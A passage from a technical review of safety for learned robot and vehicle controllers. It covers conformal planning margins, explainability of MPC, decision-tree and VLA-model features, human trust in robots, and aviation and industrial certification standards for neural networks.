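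An attacker needs many attempts against the policy, or a copy of it, to find such behaviour. Shi and colleagues' attacks on real four-legged robots, described earlier, used disturbances instead of an opponent. For ordinary traffic, it matters more that good results against familiar opponents are weak evidence of how the policy will handle unfamiliar behaviour, such as a child lying in the road.

### When the safety margin changes the crowd

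Conformal planning replaces assumptions about people with measured forecast errors. An MPC stays at least a distance q from each predicted position, where q is set from recordings to cover, say, 90 per cent of errors. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) introduced a version that works with any forecasting network. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) reported a test with three pedestrians in which 973 of 1,000 sets of paths stayed inside the predicted regions.

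This guarantee requires future motion to resemble the recordings. People may respond differently once the robot starts keeping its distance, and the radius then no longer fits their behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) simulated cars that all plan with MPC. With two cars, a radius calibrated once prevented every collision but made the robot so cautious that some runs ended in deadlock. With three, the same approach made the robot too bold, and 40.4 per cent of positions fell outside the predicted regions, against a target of 10 per cent.

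To fix this, they drive with the new radius, record the results, recalibrate and repeat until the radius settles. When they also retrained the forecasting model each time, the miss rate with three cars fell to 7.1 per cent. Without retraining, the radius started changing again if they kept repeating the process after it had settled. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) similarly alternates between planning the robot's path and calibrating the forecast for that path.

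Such a procedure may be unsafe until it settles. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore limit each change. Suppose that changing the radius by 1 metre alters the robot's plan, and thereby other agents' positions, by at most κ metres. If the present radius is r and the measured one q is smaller, the next radius is

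(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation with quadcopters, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the first update reduced the radius only to 3.82 metres. After five updates it was about 1 metre. Each new radius keeps the chosen level of safety with high probability if κ is below 1. The proof that the radius eventually settles requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover this example, where the settling was only observed.

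In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, a radius that was calibrated only once covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths, while the limited updates kept coverage at the 90 per cent target. Paths that left the predicted region didn't necessarily end in a collision, because this pedestrian moves away from the car.

The method needs an initial radius that is already safe, and many recorded runs after each change. It also assumes that other agents respond smoothly, which the driver in the merge does not. Near the point where the robot's movement counts as a commitment, a few centimetres of movement determine whether the gap becomes 18 metres or stays at 10, so no value of κ below 1 describes that driver. These repairs suit pedestrians who gradually give way better than people who make a decision. The tests by Binny and Dixit and by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues were all in simulation.

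### A traffic break on a California freeway

In November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had trouble responding to actions that people meant as instructions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold traffic back by driving slowly ahead of it, often to let crews work on the road.

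A planner that receives only positions and speeds would classify the patrol cars as slow vehicles and passing them as ordinary overtaking. The car could pass them while keeping every RSS following distance. A better forecast of the patrol cars' motion would not help, because the officers were trying to control the drivers behind them. An engineer can add a rule for traffic breaks, but that rule will not cover other signals that nobody thought to include.

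The incidents do not show that Waymo's learned planner was at fault. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways after finding, Potter reports, that their driverless operation there posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

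## Can the controllers' actions be explained, and do people trust them to the right degree?

After an incident such as the attempt to pass the police traffic break, investigators want to know why the car acted as it did. An explanation helps them only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the action rather than just a plausible cause. People who ride in a robot car or work beside a robot arm must instead judge when to rely on the machine, and a convincing explanation can make that judgement worse.

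### What an optimal controller can show

An engineer can look up an MPC's cost function, model, limits and current plan. Suppose the tipping body leans 2 cm, corrections cannot exceed 1 cm and the cost function adds x² + u² at each step. The MPC plans corrections of 1, 1, 0.54 and 0.22 cm, which bring the predicted lean to 1.4, 0.68, 0.28 and 0.11 cm. Control engineers call the limit active at the first two steps because those corrections reach it. Without the limit, the first correction would have been 1.59 cm.

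The optimiser can also supply a number for each limit, called a Lagrange multiplier, that measures what the limit costs. Suppose a delivery robot drives 100 metres at a constant speed v, and its cost is the travel time plus a penalty for energy, both in seconds:

J(v) = 100/v + 0.78v²

The cheapest speed is 4 metres per second. If the building has a limit of 2 metres per second, the robot drives at exactly 2, and the multiplier λ is the number that makes the slope of J(v) + λ(v − 2) zero there:

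λ = 100/2² − 2 × 0.78 × 2 = 21.9

Raising the limit by 0.1 metres per second would therefore save about 2.2 seconds. If the limit were 5 metres per second, the multiplier would be zero, because the robot would stay below that speed anyway. The multiplier is accurate only for small changes. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 metres per second saves 12.8 seconds, although the multiplier gives an estimate of 21.9.

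This kind of explanation is faithful by construction, because the multipliers come from the same calculation that produced the command, but it is often hard to read. In the tipping example, the multipliers for the first two corrections are 4.0 and 0.7, so the limit matters about six times as much at the first step. But the cost adds squared leans to squared corrections, so it is hard to judge whether 4.0 is large. A plan of 60 steps with four limits per step has 240 such numbers. When the problem is non-convex, the multipliers describe only the solution that the solver found. If a car passes an obstacle on the left, they contain no information about the route on the right, and the real reason for going left may be where the solver started searching.

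Even the plan can mislead people about what the controller will do. The two-step planner described earlier, which applies −0.6x, always plans a second correction of zero because its cost leaves out everything after that step. From a lean of 1 cm, it predicts a lean of 0.72 cm after two steps. But it plans again after the first step, so the lean actually falls to 0.36 cm.

Knowing the cost function may not help much either. In *ZipMPC*, Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues (2025) simulated a race car controlled by an MPC with hand-designed cost weights. When the MPC planned 45 steps ahead, a lap took 9.9 seconds. With the same weights and 12 steps, it took 20.4 seconds, and with 6 steps the car never finished.

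### Learning the cost and keeping the optimiser

Rickenbach and colleagues wanted the short-horizon MPC to drive like the long-horizon one without needing more computation. In their method, a network receives the car's state and the curvature of the track ahead, and adjusts the weights in the short MPC's cost function. Training compares the first few steps of the short plan with those of the long plan, then works back through the optimiser to find how each weight should change.

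| Car model | Steps planned, short and long | Lap with short MPC | Lap with ZipMPC | Lap with long MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 and 25 | 9.1 s | 8.4 s | 8.3 s |
| With tyre forces | 12 and 45 | 20.4 s | 12.8 s | 9.9 s |
| With tyre forces | 6 and 45 | Never finished | 12.8 s, finishing at least 80% of attempts | 9.9 s |

With tyre forces included, ZipMPC needed 77 to 88 per cent less computing time per step than the long MPC, but its laps were still clearly slower. It also improved lap times on two tracks it had not trained on.

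An engineer can read the learned weights. The weight for sideways position was positive in right-hand bends and negative in left-hand ones, and it closely followed the average curvature ahead. The optimiser uses these weights, so they faithfully describe the last stage of the calculation. The network that chooses them remains unexplained, and its correlation with curvature describes its behaviour only on the track tested. Rickenbach and colleagues also caution that their controller does not inherit the long MPC's guarantees.

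Keeping the optimiser also had a practical benefit. On the simple car model, a network that copied the long MPC's commands directly never completed a lap, even though its average error over the first five steps was less than half that of the short MPC, which finished every time.

### Replacing the network with a tree or a formula

Another option is to copy the finished network into something a person can read. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that does this for policies trained by RL. It produces a decision tree, a series of comparisons such as "is the pole leaning right by more than two degrees?" that ends in a command.

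VIPER runs DAgger with the network as the expert, but concentrates on the states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. At a lean of 4.9 cm, the tipping body falls unless it gets nearly the full correction, while at 0.1 cm almost any small command keeps it from falling. VIPER measures the potential loss in each state as the difference between the reward expected if the network stays in control and the reward expected after the worst possible action.

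| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree lost 4 per cent of the reward on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and nothing on the other tasks. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly.

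Anyone can follow a tree with three nodes, but the HalfCheetah tree has nearly ten thousand. If it is balanced, each command depends on about a dozen comparisons. An engineer could read those after an incident but could not hold the whole tree in mind to predict what the robot will do next. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that a program can always list the rules behind one action of a VIPER tree, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Smaller trees may sometimes perform as well, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

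A decision tree that earns the same reward as a network may still act differently. In simplified Pong, a verification program found that the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The network did not have this fault, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network could miss such a ball too.

The problem disappears if the robot runs the tree instead of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended. Because the tree was readable, they could see which part of it produced the bad action. They added one node at the top to select a safer action, and the program proved in about five seconds that the new tree never loses.

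These trees need named quantities as inputs, such as the ball's position and speed. For a robot that works from camera images, someone must first write or train a program that finds the objects, and the tree does not explain that program's mistakes.

*From Data to Decisions* (Rani, 2025) uses formulas instead of a tree. It fits quadratic formulas to the commands of an MPC for a simulated F-18 aircraft and a quadcopter, and presents the result as interpretable. Such a formula has six coefficients with two variables but 91 with twelve, and each command needs its own formula. Rani splits the aircraft's motion into smaller parts with separate formulas, which keeps each one shorter, and analyses the stability of those parts with Lyapunov functions.

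### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that influenced a command, usually by calculating how much the command would change if each pixel changed slightly. It doesn't alter the policy, so it doesn't reduce its performance. For the tipping-body policy that repeats half of its last command, the map would put all the weight on the last command and none on the lean, which would reveal the causal confusion.

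But testing small changes can be misleading. Under the LQR rule capped at 1 cm, a body that leans 2 cm gets the maximum correction, and it would get the same correction if it leaned slightly more or less. The map would therefore mark the lean as irrelevant, although the lean is the only reason for the correction.

Tests of saliency maps have given mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, and some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps cannot be explaining what the network learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested explanations that people had drawn from saliency maps of RL policies for Atari games by changing the game scenes. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

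A stronger test is to remove the highlighted part and check whether the action changes. Kim and Canny (2017) did this for an imitation policy that steers a car from camera images, and discarded the highlighted regions that made no difference. Their method did not make the steering less accurate. But an image with a patch missing is unlike the training data, so the steering may change partly because the image is unfamiliar.

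Small-change estimates can also fail inside larger models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used them to estimate which layers carry the effect of the instruction in two vision-language-action models. They then measured the effect exactly by swapping in activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The estimate closely matched the exact effect in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so an engineer would have to repeat this check for every new model.

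### Features inside vision-language-action models

Since 2025, several groups have looked for patterns in these activations that correspond to human concepts. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, picked out neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "low" and forced them to be active. On a real arm, activating the "low" neurons made the robot carry a toy closer to the table. Activating the "slow" neurons produced commands for smaller movements, but these were only calculated, and the arm carried out the unaltered commands in that test. Activating the "high", "fast" or random neurons made little difference.

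Single neurons often mix several concepts, so later work mostly uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports features for movements and objects, and others that respond only to particular training episodes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swann's group classed at most one feature in ten as general. Most laboratories adapt a model to their own robot by training it further on a small dataset, and Swann's group reports that this increases memorisation.

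A person can easily see a pattern in a handful of examples, so a feature's name needs to be tested. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) chooses the features in advance, so each reading can be checked against a known value. Ahmed and colleagues also fix their list of concepts beforehand, and they keep a name only if the concept is true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature is active in new runs. Fewer features pass this test, but the names are more reliable. They argue that memorised features partly result from averaging activations across a whole image, and that many general features appear when the autoencoder treats each position separately.

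They then forced features on during simulated runs. In a model called OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the feature's direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 for 12 of 14 directions of movement. In π0.5, forcing on the feature for one direction cut movement in that direction from 36 per cent of steps to 6, even though the feature correctly predicted what the arm would do next. An engineer who had tested only the prediction would therefore have adjusted the feature the wrong way. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions.

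The same group uses the features to detect failures and has a language model write a short diagnosis. On simulated tasks with π0.5, the detector caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. The diagnoses were much less accurate, naming the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and in 3 of the 8 eligible cases on a real robot placing a pot and lid on a stove. For OpenVLA, the language model's answers agreed with the recorded features 85 to 89 per cent of the time, so most of the error came from the features themselves. Their concepts do not cover every stage of a task, so a diagnosis can match them and still be wrong about the failure.

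Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, give a good reason not to judge such methods by statistical fit. When they replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction that captured over 95 per cent of the variation, success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. As in behaviour cloning, a small average error made the policy fail almost every time once it was in control. This autoencoder had averaged over the 50 positions in a series of commands. One that treated each position separately kept success at 81 per cent.

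They also show that a network can contain information without using it. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of each model with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 and GR00T reacted little when the instruction named an object absent from the scene, but strongly when it swapped left and right. Their measure is the distance from a recorded demonstration, so it shows that the wording affects what the models do, but not whether they understand it.

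In their most striking experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded the policy's activations while a real arm did one task and inserted them while it was supposed to do another. The arm did the recorded task in all 26 runs for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the two tasks swapped. This happened in none of 49 runs without the insertion and in one of 48 with random activations. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. They conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why such models fail when objects are moved slightly. However, the experiment is open to a different reading.

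However, they inserted the activations near the end of the network, where even a policy that locates objects perfectly would already have converted the image into a target position. An MPC given an old target would also go to the old position. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object in its new place. The experiment is good evidence about where the network stores its target, but only weakly supports the claim that the network cannot compute a new one.

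### A readable controller can still fail

Explaining a controller's individual actions and guaranteeing its overall behavior are separate tasks. The copy u = −0.1x consists of one number, so every command it gives is easy to explain, but the tipping body still falls over. In Bastani and colleagues' pole experiment, both the network and the tree earned a perfect reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They obtained a provably stable three-node tree by copying an expert based on LQR instead. Conversely, a verifier can prove that a network with thousands of weights is stable, but the proof doesn't explain why the network gives any particular command.

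### What it means to trust a robot to the right degree

The usual framework for trust in machines comes from Lee and See (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation where that person is vulnerable. Reliance is the resulting behavior. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads people to use a machine where it fails, and too little leads them to ignore one that works.

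People need to know how a robot's reliability varies with circumstances, as well as its average. Suppose a robot sorts parts correctly 95 per cent of the time in good light and 40 per cent in poor light, a worker manages 80 per cent in either, and one part in ten arrives in poor light. A worker who knows only that the robot is right 89.5 per cent of the time overall will always use it, because that is better than 80 per cent. A worker who takes over in poor light raises the overall success rate to 93.5 per cent. Lee and See treat this sensitivity to circumstances as a separate property, which they call specificity.

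### Experiments with people

Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency to see if people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. The robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, navigating poorly for half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used before. All 26 followed it. Because this included all 13 who had seen it navigate poorly, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 79 per cent of similar people would do the same. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

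This is strong evidence that people can over-rely on a robot under pressure, although some participants may have suspected that the emergency was staged. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so the result doesn't show how people respond to any particular kind of controller.

Showing people how certain a machine is can help them trust it to the right degree. In a simulator study by Helldin and colleagues (2013), 59 drivers supervised an automated car in snow, and one group saw a display of how well the car could cope. On average, that group took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also reported less trust in the car, and that lower trust was probably more accurate.

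The benefit depends on a display that warns before the failure, which is difficult when an imitation policy's commands stay consistent as it fails.

Explanations have a less clear effect. Omeiza and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a driving simulator as passengers of an automated car. Specific explanations made them feel safer when the car made few perception errors, but more anxious when the explanations revealed mistakes. That anxiety may have been justified, and a designer who measures success by passengers' comfort would be tempted to hide the errors.

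Kaufman and colleagues (2024) gave 232 people accurate or faulty explanations of identical simulated driving. Faulty explanations lowered people's comfort in relying on the car and their ratings of how well it drove. People evidently judge the driving partly by the explanation, which suggests that a fluent explanation could also make bad driving look good. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that when people answered questions with an AI's advice, explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

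Edmonds and colleagues (2019) showed people a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles, and gave them different kinds of explanation. People trusted the robot more when they saw a live display of its internal decisions than when they read a written summary. But the explanations that led to the most trust did not necessarily correspond to the parts of the model that contributed most to opening the bottle.

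None of these experiments compared a learned controller with a model-based one on the same robot, so they give no reason to think that people judge either kind more accurately. A fair comparison would match the two controllers' success rates and then measure whether people stop relying on each where it tends to fail. People could misjudge both, since most wouldn't expect a camera turned by 5 degrees to make a learned controller fail, and most couldn't tell a lean that an MPC can correct from one that it can't.

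### Explanation or tested reliability?

Rudin (2019) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, because explanations added afterwards to an opaque model often misrepresent how it works. The strongest practical reasons for explanations are debugging and accountability. Bastani and colleagues could repair their Pong player because they could see which branch of its decision tree was wrong. After an injury, someone has to establish whether the sensor, the model, the cost function or the policy was at fault, and in some cases the law entitles people to an explanation.

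London (2019) takes the opposite view for medicine. Doctors rightly prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands if trials show that they work, and he argues that the same standard should apply to AI. The poor quality of the available explanations supports this view for robots. A diagnosis that is right in 15 of 48 cases is no basis for deciding whether a robot is safe to use, whereas a few hundred well-run trials could be.

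London's argument is more convincing for that decision, but it assumes that the trials resemble later use. Explanations can help when this assumption is in doubt. For example, a car that brakes when its dashboard light comes on could pass many tests on recorded driving. If a saliency map highlighted the light, the engineer would know to test the car with the light covered. Even an unreliable explanation is useful here, because the next trial will show whether it was right.

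Some questions about a single action can be answered without understanding the network. If the robot records its sensor readings and any random numbers the policy used, an investigator can rerun the policy with one thing changed, such as the dashboard light switched off, and see whether the robot would still have braked. The answer is faithful for that moment, and the method works equally well for an MPC, but the investigator has to think of the right thing to change.

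## What evidence do regulators and standards accept?

Regulators have to decide in advance whether people may fly in a machine or work beside it, so they can't wait to rerun its control policy after an accident, as an investigator can. Aviation has some of the strictest rules for this decision, and its regulators have spent several years working out how to apply them to neural networks.

### How engineers certify ordinary software

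Engineers first ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. The worst outcome determines the software's design assurance level (DAL). For large aircraft, the levels correspond roughly to these targets, leaving out level E, which has no effect on safety:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the whole system | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One in a billion flight hours | Every condition that can change a decision in the code |
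| B | Hazardous | One in 10 million | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | One in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | One in 1,000 | No coverage target |

Under the zero-failure rule, nobody could run enough tests to show that software meets the level A target, so the usual software standard, DO-178C, requires a strict development process instead. Engineers break each requirement for the aircraft into smaller ones until every piece of code can be traced to a requirement. They test the code against those requirements and measure how much of it the tests run.

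For the tipping body, one requirement might limit corrections to 1 cm. A programmer adds a line that runs only when the computed correction exceeds 1 cm, and an inspector can trace this line to the requirement. Under the LQR rule, the line runs only at leans above 1.26 cm. If no test includes such a lean, the coverage report shows that the line never ran, so the engineers know a test is missing.

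This method reveals very little about a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. The poor copy with slope −0.1 would pass as easily as a good one.

Tracing requirements doesn't work for neural networks either. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a network with thousands of weights, where no one can derive any of the weights from a higher-level requirement. Engineers may also be unable to list the ways the network could fail, which is a standard step in a safety assessment. Conventional methods can still show that the aircraft's computer evaluates the network correctly, but not that the weights are right.

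### The rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance before it approves products. In its concept papers, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the network performs well on new inputs. Engineers must document where the data came from, test the network on separate data and freeze it before it flies. They must also provide explanations suited to developers and pilots. Where nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects other safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

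Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a newer draft of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which adds RL and systems that operate without a human present. The consultation closed in August.

The binding rules are also unfinished. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which responds to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards such requirements.

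The FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant, starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A fixed network can go through safety checks once per version. The FAA treats systems that keep learning as a research topic, because nobody can check each version before it flies.

Both regulators are helping to write a joint standard, which the engineering society SAE International calls ARP6983 and the European standards body EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need in order to cover RL is due in June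 2027.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor can trigger a switch from an unproven function, such as a neural network, to a backup. This approach follows the Simplex architecture and doesn't require evaluating the network itself. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment, but the unproven function need not.

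| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Mainly offline supervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, consultation closed | Adds RL and symbolic AI |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Proposal from November 2025 | General requirements for AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Offline supervised learning, up to level C |
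| FAA roadmap, first version | Strategy, not a rule | Fixed networks first |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Active standard | Any kind, behind a monitor and backup |

### Supervised learning is not always the safer kind

The joint committee limits its first edition to offline supervised learning to reduce risk. This makes sense for a network that reads runway signs, because its answer does not change the next image much. It is less convincing for a controller, because the training method is a poor guide to risk once a network's outputs affect its later inputs. Behaviour cloning is offline supervised learning, so the standard could cover an imitation policy but not one trained by RL. Yet imitation policies suffer from compounding error, and there is less evidence that they are robust to disturbances than there is for RL policies.

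Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the FAA, which finds that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence level and sensitivity to small input changes, and for the completeness of its data.

The copy with slope −0.1 does well on expected error and sensitivity, because it matches the recorded commands closely and its own command barely changes with the lean. But it falls because its sensitivity is too low. The data requirement would catch the problem if someone defined the operating range as leans of up to 1 cm, since the recordings stop at 0.02 cm. A regulator would still need a closed-loop test to know whether a copy trained on wider data was stable.

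### Collision avoidance as a test case

Collision avoidance is a useful test because the correct output is known in advance. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots or drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers modelled how two aircraft might move and used dynamic programming, a method of optimal control, to calculate a value for each possible advisory in each situation. The onboard computer looks up the situation in a table of these values and chooses the advisory with the highest value.

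The table is too big for current avionics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the original output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers have therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in less space, but a network that is right 99 per cent of the time could still output an instruction for the pilot to turn towards the other aircraft.

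A Safety Net combines the network with a small table of its mistakes. The construction is simple:

1. Train a network on every entry of the original table, with no data held back. Overfitting is welcome here because the network only has to memorise.
2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store the correct advisory for each entry the network gets wrong.
4. In flight, check the stored corrections first, and use the network only if there is none.

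The combined system then matches the original table at every entry, even if the network is poor, though a worse network needs more corrections. EASA asks for a bound on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Such a bound is hard to prove for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that the exhaustive check makes this gap zero within the table.

They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X:

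| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

On a desktop processor, each advisory took less than a tenth of a millisecond on average, and ACAS X needs only about one per second.

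Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes for ACAS X. This makes the savings look larger than they are, because the simplified systems have far fewer entries and a Safety Net returns only the best advisory, not the value of every advisory. A plain array that stored the best advisory in one byte per entry would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, much less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but an array that packed two advisories into each byte would need only 17 MiB.

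Compression may still be worthwhile for the real systems. For the full horizontal system, each part of the table that now has 54,000 entries would have about 1.2 billion. Nobody knows how many corrections a Safety Net of that size would need.

### Between the grid points

Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The Safety Net rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original system interpolates between the values at neighbouring points. The guarantee of correct output therefore applies only at the grid points.

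Rounding can change how a controller behaves even when every stored command is correct. Suppose an engineer stores the exact LQR command for the tipping body at every whole centimetre of lean, and the controller rounds each measured lean to the nearest centimetre. Any lean below 0.5 cm then gets no correction, so it grows until it passes 0.5 cm. The body keeps rocking by up to 0.6 cm, even without disturbances. Interpolating between the stored commands would reproduce the LQR rule exactly in this range.

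For this controller, the argument used for approximate MPC can cover the gaps. Rounding changes the command by at most 0.4 cm, and the LQR rule tolerates errors of up to 0.49 cm, so the lean stays within 1 cm. This argument is harder to apply to collision avoidance, where the advice can jump from "turn left" to "turn right" between neighbouring points.

The grid is also fairly coarse. The horizontal system has 41 bearings for the other aircraft, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, or almost 800 feet sideways at a distance of 10,000 feet. For comparison, two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically count as a near mid-air collision. The check at the grid points doesn't prove that the rounded advisory is good, although it may be.

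In 2021, Damour and colleagues built an earlier Safety Net that covered whole regions instead of points, which is a stronger result. A verifier tried to prove that the network's advice matched the table throughout each of 304,000 boxes, and the system stored the table's answer for every box where the verifier found no proof. The work covered only one combination of speeds, and only encounters with no time left before the closest approach.

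Neither version proves that the original table prevents collisions. A table can be optimal for its model and still give bad advice if a pilot reacts more slowly than the model assumes or a sensor misreports the other aircraft's position. The simplified horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the real standards cover speeds up to 600 knots.

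Despite these gaps, the evidence for this network is much stronger than for most learned systems. The draft joint standard would probably still exclude it from airliners, even though someone can check its every output, because the draft allows learned software only up to level C and engineers have usually developed collision avoidance software to level B.

The method needs a finite table of correct answers. The table would be too large for a robot with many state variables, and a policy that uses camera images to imitate a person has no table to check against.

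### Learned functions that regulators have approved or engineers have flown

The clearest example of regulatory acceptance is a small neural network that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that took too much computation. A wrong recommendation would have minor consequences because the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function is level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then approved a document setting out how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

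Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can certify learned systems. Cofer works for Collins, and the claim is slightly overstated. The FAA agreed on what evidence would count for an advisory system, but a network that moves the aircraft's control surfaces would raise much harder questions.

Researchers have flown learned controllers with more authority, but under experimental rules. In 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force had software agents trained at least partly by RL fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA reported that the pilots never had to during the dogfights. In the 2000s, NASA flew an F-15 with a neural network that kept adapting in flight. The network added corrections to a conventional controller, which could keep working without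 it.

In all these cases, a person or a conventional controller could take over. The flights show that a learned controller can fly an aircraft, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail without that backup.

Small drones may offer a quicker route to approval. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for some small drones, even for functions whose failure could lead to loss of control, because a crash would probably harm fewer people. Such drones could provide the flight experience that regulators lack for larger aircraft.

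### Robots on the ground

Factory robots already separate control from protection in a similar way. ISO 10218 (last revised in 2025), the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits. These functions typically must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A manufacturer can let a learned policy move the arm if these functions work regardless of what the policy does.

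This arrangement is much harder to apply to a robot that balances, because a protective stop can make the robot fall onto someone. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

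EU law also treats safety functions separately. From January 2027, the 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this wording covers a network that is frozen after training.

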